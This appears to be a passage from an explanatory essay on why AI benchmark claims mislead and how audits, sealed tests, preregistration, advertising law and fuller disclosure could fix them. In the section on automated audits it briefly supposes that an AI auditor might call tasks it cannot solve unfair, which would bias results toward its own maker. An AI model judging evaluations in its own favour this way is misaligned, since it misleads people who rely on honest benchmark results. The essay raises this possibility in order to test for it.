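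- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- details that the hidden tests require but the task descriptions leave out
- what the makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where it would make the most difference. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for rivals and didn't say what was in the test or how anyone had checked it. The gain would be statistically reliable if the test had 5,000 tasks, but with 100 tasks, each score would have a margin of error of about nine points and the gain could easily be due to chance.

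An audit trail also needs to include how the auditors chose the tasks they reviewed. A company that audits only the tasks its own model fails, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, will remove faults that lower its score and keep the ones that raise it. Reviewing a random sample would avoid this.

Publishing a verdict on each task would give away a private test, so companies could instead publish the number of faults of each kind and let an outside body check the details. Cost is a more serious problem, since a university group could hardly afford a review on the scale of OpenAI's.

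### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

AI models may make such audits cheaper. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in a task's instructions, software environment and grading code. The system checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Developers had used some of these benchmarks in five recent model releases, including those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the others came from papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

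The system reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks.

| Field | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|
| Safety | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 38.4% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| All nine fields | 25.7% |

If these figures are right, coding and mathematics benchmarks are the soundest, even though they have had the most public criticism. Safety and medical benchmarks often rely on judge models and rubrics, and Wang and colleagues found more faults where the grading was complicated.

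To check the system, they compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix. The system found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. On BixBench, a biology benchmark with a list of known faults, half of its findings matched the list exactly and 71% matched at least partly. Unmatched findings may still be correct, because such lists can be incomplete.

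These checks allow a rough correction. If 70% of the reported faults are real, the estimated share of broken tasks falls from 25.7% to 18%. If the system also misses a third of the real faults, the estimate rises to about 27%. The overall estimate is therefore believable, but a person still needs to check the verdict on any one task.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and it changed some rankings. Removing broken tasks should raise scores, but so would removing hard tasks that the auditor mistook for broken ones. The auditor is also an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's models compete on these benchmarks. If Claude tends to call a task unfair when it can't solve it, removing those tasks would help Claude. Repeating the audit with models from other companies would test for this.

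An automated audit also can't establish whether a benchmark represents the work a customer cares about, so the support company's benchmark of routine cases could pass with no faults.

### Independently supervised tests

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests like university entrance exams. In its system, PeerBench, a network of reviewers writes the questions and keeps them secret until the test begins. Every model runs in the same sealed environment, which logs the model's inputs and outputs. After each round, the reviewers replace some of the questions and may publish the old ones. Before a test, they publish a *hash* of the questions, a short code computed from the text. Anyone can later recompute it and confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

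This would take several choices away from the company, including which tasks to use, what conditions to run them under, and whether to rerun the test until the score looks good. Wohnig and colleagues accept that it needs more initial work than an ordinary benchmark, and they would charge developers for computing.

Writing new questions is a recurring expense. Based on the rough estimate of what FrontierMath cost, replacing a fifth of a similar test would cost between $80,000 and $400,000 each round. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a test that depends on such payments gives its biggest customers some influence over it.

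The sealed environment may be harder to arrange than the funding. For a closed model to run there, its developer must either hand over the model, its most valuable secret, or build secure hardware that both sides trust. If the model stays on the developer's computers, each question is secret only until its first use. Customers also learn little from a single environment about products that each run in their own harness. Wohnig and colleagues offer PeerBench as an addition to open benchmarks, which seems the right role for it.

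NIST has begun something similar on a small scale. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on data it withholds from their developers. Outside organisations supply the data and tasks, and NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests, but the timing depends on capacity. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* (PYMNTS) reports that the programme will focus at first on models that handle images as well as text. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out.

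### Separate results for fixed and open conditions

Chip makers had to settle a similar argument about test conditions. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that an industry consortium has run since 2018, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. A chip maker could get a faster time by building a better chip or by swapping in a model that needs less work, so MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, everyone uses the same reference model and nearly the same procedure, so the results mostly reflect the hardware and its software. In the open division, entrants may change the model or the method but must keep the same problem and data.

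The same separation would suit language models. A company could publish one score in a closed column, using a standard harness, a fixed budget and a single attempt, and another in an open column, using any setup it chooses. Grok 3's result from 64 votes would then have gone in the open column and o3-mini's single attempt in the closed one, and both companies could still have published their best scores.

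MLPerf also labels each system as available to buy or rent, as a preview, or as a research system. With similar labels, readers would have known that the version of o3 that scored 25% on FrontierMath and the version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on LMArena were not the released products.

MLPerf shows that competitors can agree on rules and check one another's entries. But entrants still choose which of its tests to enter, so the rules don't prevent selective publication. MLPerf also measures speed, which is easier to define than reasoning. Companies that accept its rules may never agree on which tasks count as reasoning.

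### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has tried to prevent selective publication by having researchers register a trial before they collect the data and name its *primary outcome*, the result by which they will judge the treatment. If a drug then fails to prevent deaths but happens to lower blood pressure, they can't claim they had set out to study blood pressure.

In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published a study of 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Only the later trials had been registered in advance.

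The fall is far too large to be due to chance, but the study can't prove that registration caused it. Registration arrived for all the trials at about the same time, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes in that period. Ordinary heart care improved, for example, so patients in the comparison groups did better and a new drug had less room to show a benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out industry funding, which made no difference to the chance of a positive result, and the share of trials that used a placebo, which hadn't changed.

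Another of their findings fits the registration explanation well. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the rate before 2000. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows how often researchers switched outcomes in the earlier trials.

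Before testing, an AI company could register its benchmarks, its test conditions and the number of variants it will try. CAISI did part of this when it chose its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing any results. But a heart trial takes years, while a company can run most benchmarks in about a day, so it could test its model privately and then register the benchmarks where the model wins. Registration would constrain a company much more if the test used new questions that the company could not have tried beforehand.

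### True claims that are deceptive in US law

American advertising law already prohibits some accurate claims that mislead by leaving out information. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any sentence was false.

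A case about cigarette advertising closely resembles the benchmark tables that companies publish when they launch AI models. In 1942 *Reader's Digest* published laboratory tests of several brands and told smokers that the differences were too small to matter. Lorillard then advertised that its brand, Old Gold, had come out lowest in nicotine, tars and resins, though the margin was tiny. The measurements were real, but in 1950 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against the advertisements and called telling less than the whole truth "a well known method of deception".

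A company that announces the "best coding model" based on a 0.9-point lead takes a similar risk, particularly if its own documents show that the lead is within the margin of error. A footnote may not protect it, since the FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression and doesn't assume that people read the small print. But the law also considers how the intended audience would understand the advertisement, and engineers who know what "cons@64" means are harder to mislead than people choosing a chatbot. Vague praise such as "our smartest model yet" usually creates no liability, because nobody can test it.

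Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If they say that tests prove the claim, they must have tests that do. Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, a separate law, and can win by showing that the test cited in an advertisement doesn't support the advertised claim. AI companies have a reason not to sue each other, because their own launch tables would get the same scrutiny.

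### Pieces Technologies and Workado

In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI system summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had devised its own measures of accuracy and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

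A severe error rate below one in 100,000 summaries is very hard to establish. Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. The measured rate also depends on what counts as "severe" and on whether the reviewers notice every error.

The settlement requires Pieces to define any such measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result, or to have an independent auditor support its claims. These terms are close to what STREAM and NIST recommend, but a state can enforce them. The case is a weaker precedent for accurate but incomplete scores, because Texas doubted the numbers' accuracy and no court ruled on it.

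A federal case from 2025 is closer to the problem of unrepresentative tests. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, and that independent tests on general text put its accuracy at 53%, little better than chance. Workado's customers needed the tool to be accurate on blog posts and web pages. In August 2025 the FTC finalized an order forbidding Workado from making claims about its products' effectiveness without reliable evidence. This case also ended in a settlement, which binds only the company that signed it.

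### AI laws in Europe and the United States

The newer AI laws deal mostly with safety and with what regulators may see. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a model's test methods and results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Most of this documentation goes to officials and is not published. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

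The Act requires more for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers of these systems must tell customers, in the instructions for use, how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until as late as December 2027.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets the attorney general require a company to disclose the metrics it uses to evaluate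 its system's performance and the system's known limitations.

None of these laws requires a company to list every benchmark it ran, say how many variants it tried or test its rivals under the same conditions. xAI could have obeyed all of these laws and still published its chart of Grok 3's mathematics scores. Advertising law still constrains ordinary claims about ability more than these laws do, and it works better when those claims are specific and can be checked.

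### A model disclosure

ISED's minimum disclosure list for evaluators covers the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. A disclosure that also explains how results were selected can still fit on one page. In this invented example, the company with the customer-support agent has replaced its benchmark of routine cases with a sample of the whole job.

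| Disclosure | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Claim:** the agent solves 77% of English-language support cases at online shops without human help. | Readers applying the score to other kinds of work |
| **Result:** 385 of 500 cases, with a 95% margin of 3.7 points either way. | Readers treating a lead of a point or two as real |
| **By type:** routine 95%, multi-step 60%, disputed 20%. | An average that hides the worst failures |
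| **Tasks:** a random sample of all cases that six shops closed in June. | The company picking easy cases |
| **Interests:** we designed the test and sell the agent. The six shops are our customers. | A hidden conflict of interest |
| **Access:** an outside firm held the cases and ran the test. Our developers have not seen them. | Tuning the agent to the questions |
| **Product:** the version on sale since 1 September, at its default settings. | A score for a model that nobody can buy |
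| **Conditions:** our standard harness, one attempt, ten minutes and an average of $0.40 per case. | Extra attempts or computation that customers don't get |
| **Grading:** two support managers, who did not know which agent had handled a case. | A judge model favouring its own family |
| **Audit:** the outside firm reviewed all 500 cases and found 20 faulty. The score on the other 480 is 79%. | Faulty tasks distorting the result unnoticed |
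| **Rival:** the leading competitor, in its own standard harness with the same limits, solved 83%. | A comparison under unequal conditions, or with weak rivals only |
| **Selection:** we registered this test in May. We tried three variants on other cases and sent only the winner for this test. We ran four benchmarks on it and have published all four. | Publishing the luckiest variant or the most flattering benchmark |
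| **Not tested:** other languages, telephone calls and the cost of wrong answers. | Readers taking silence as a good result |
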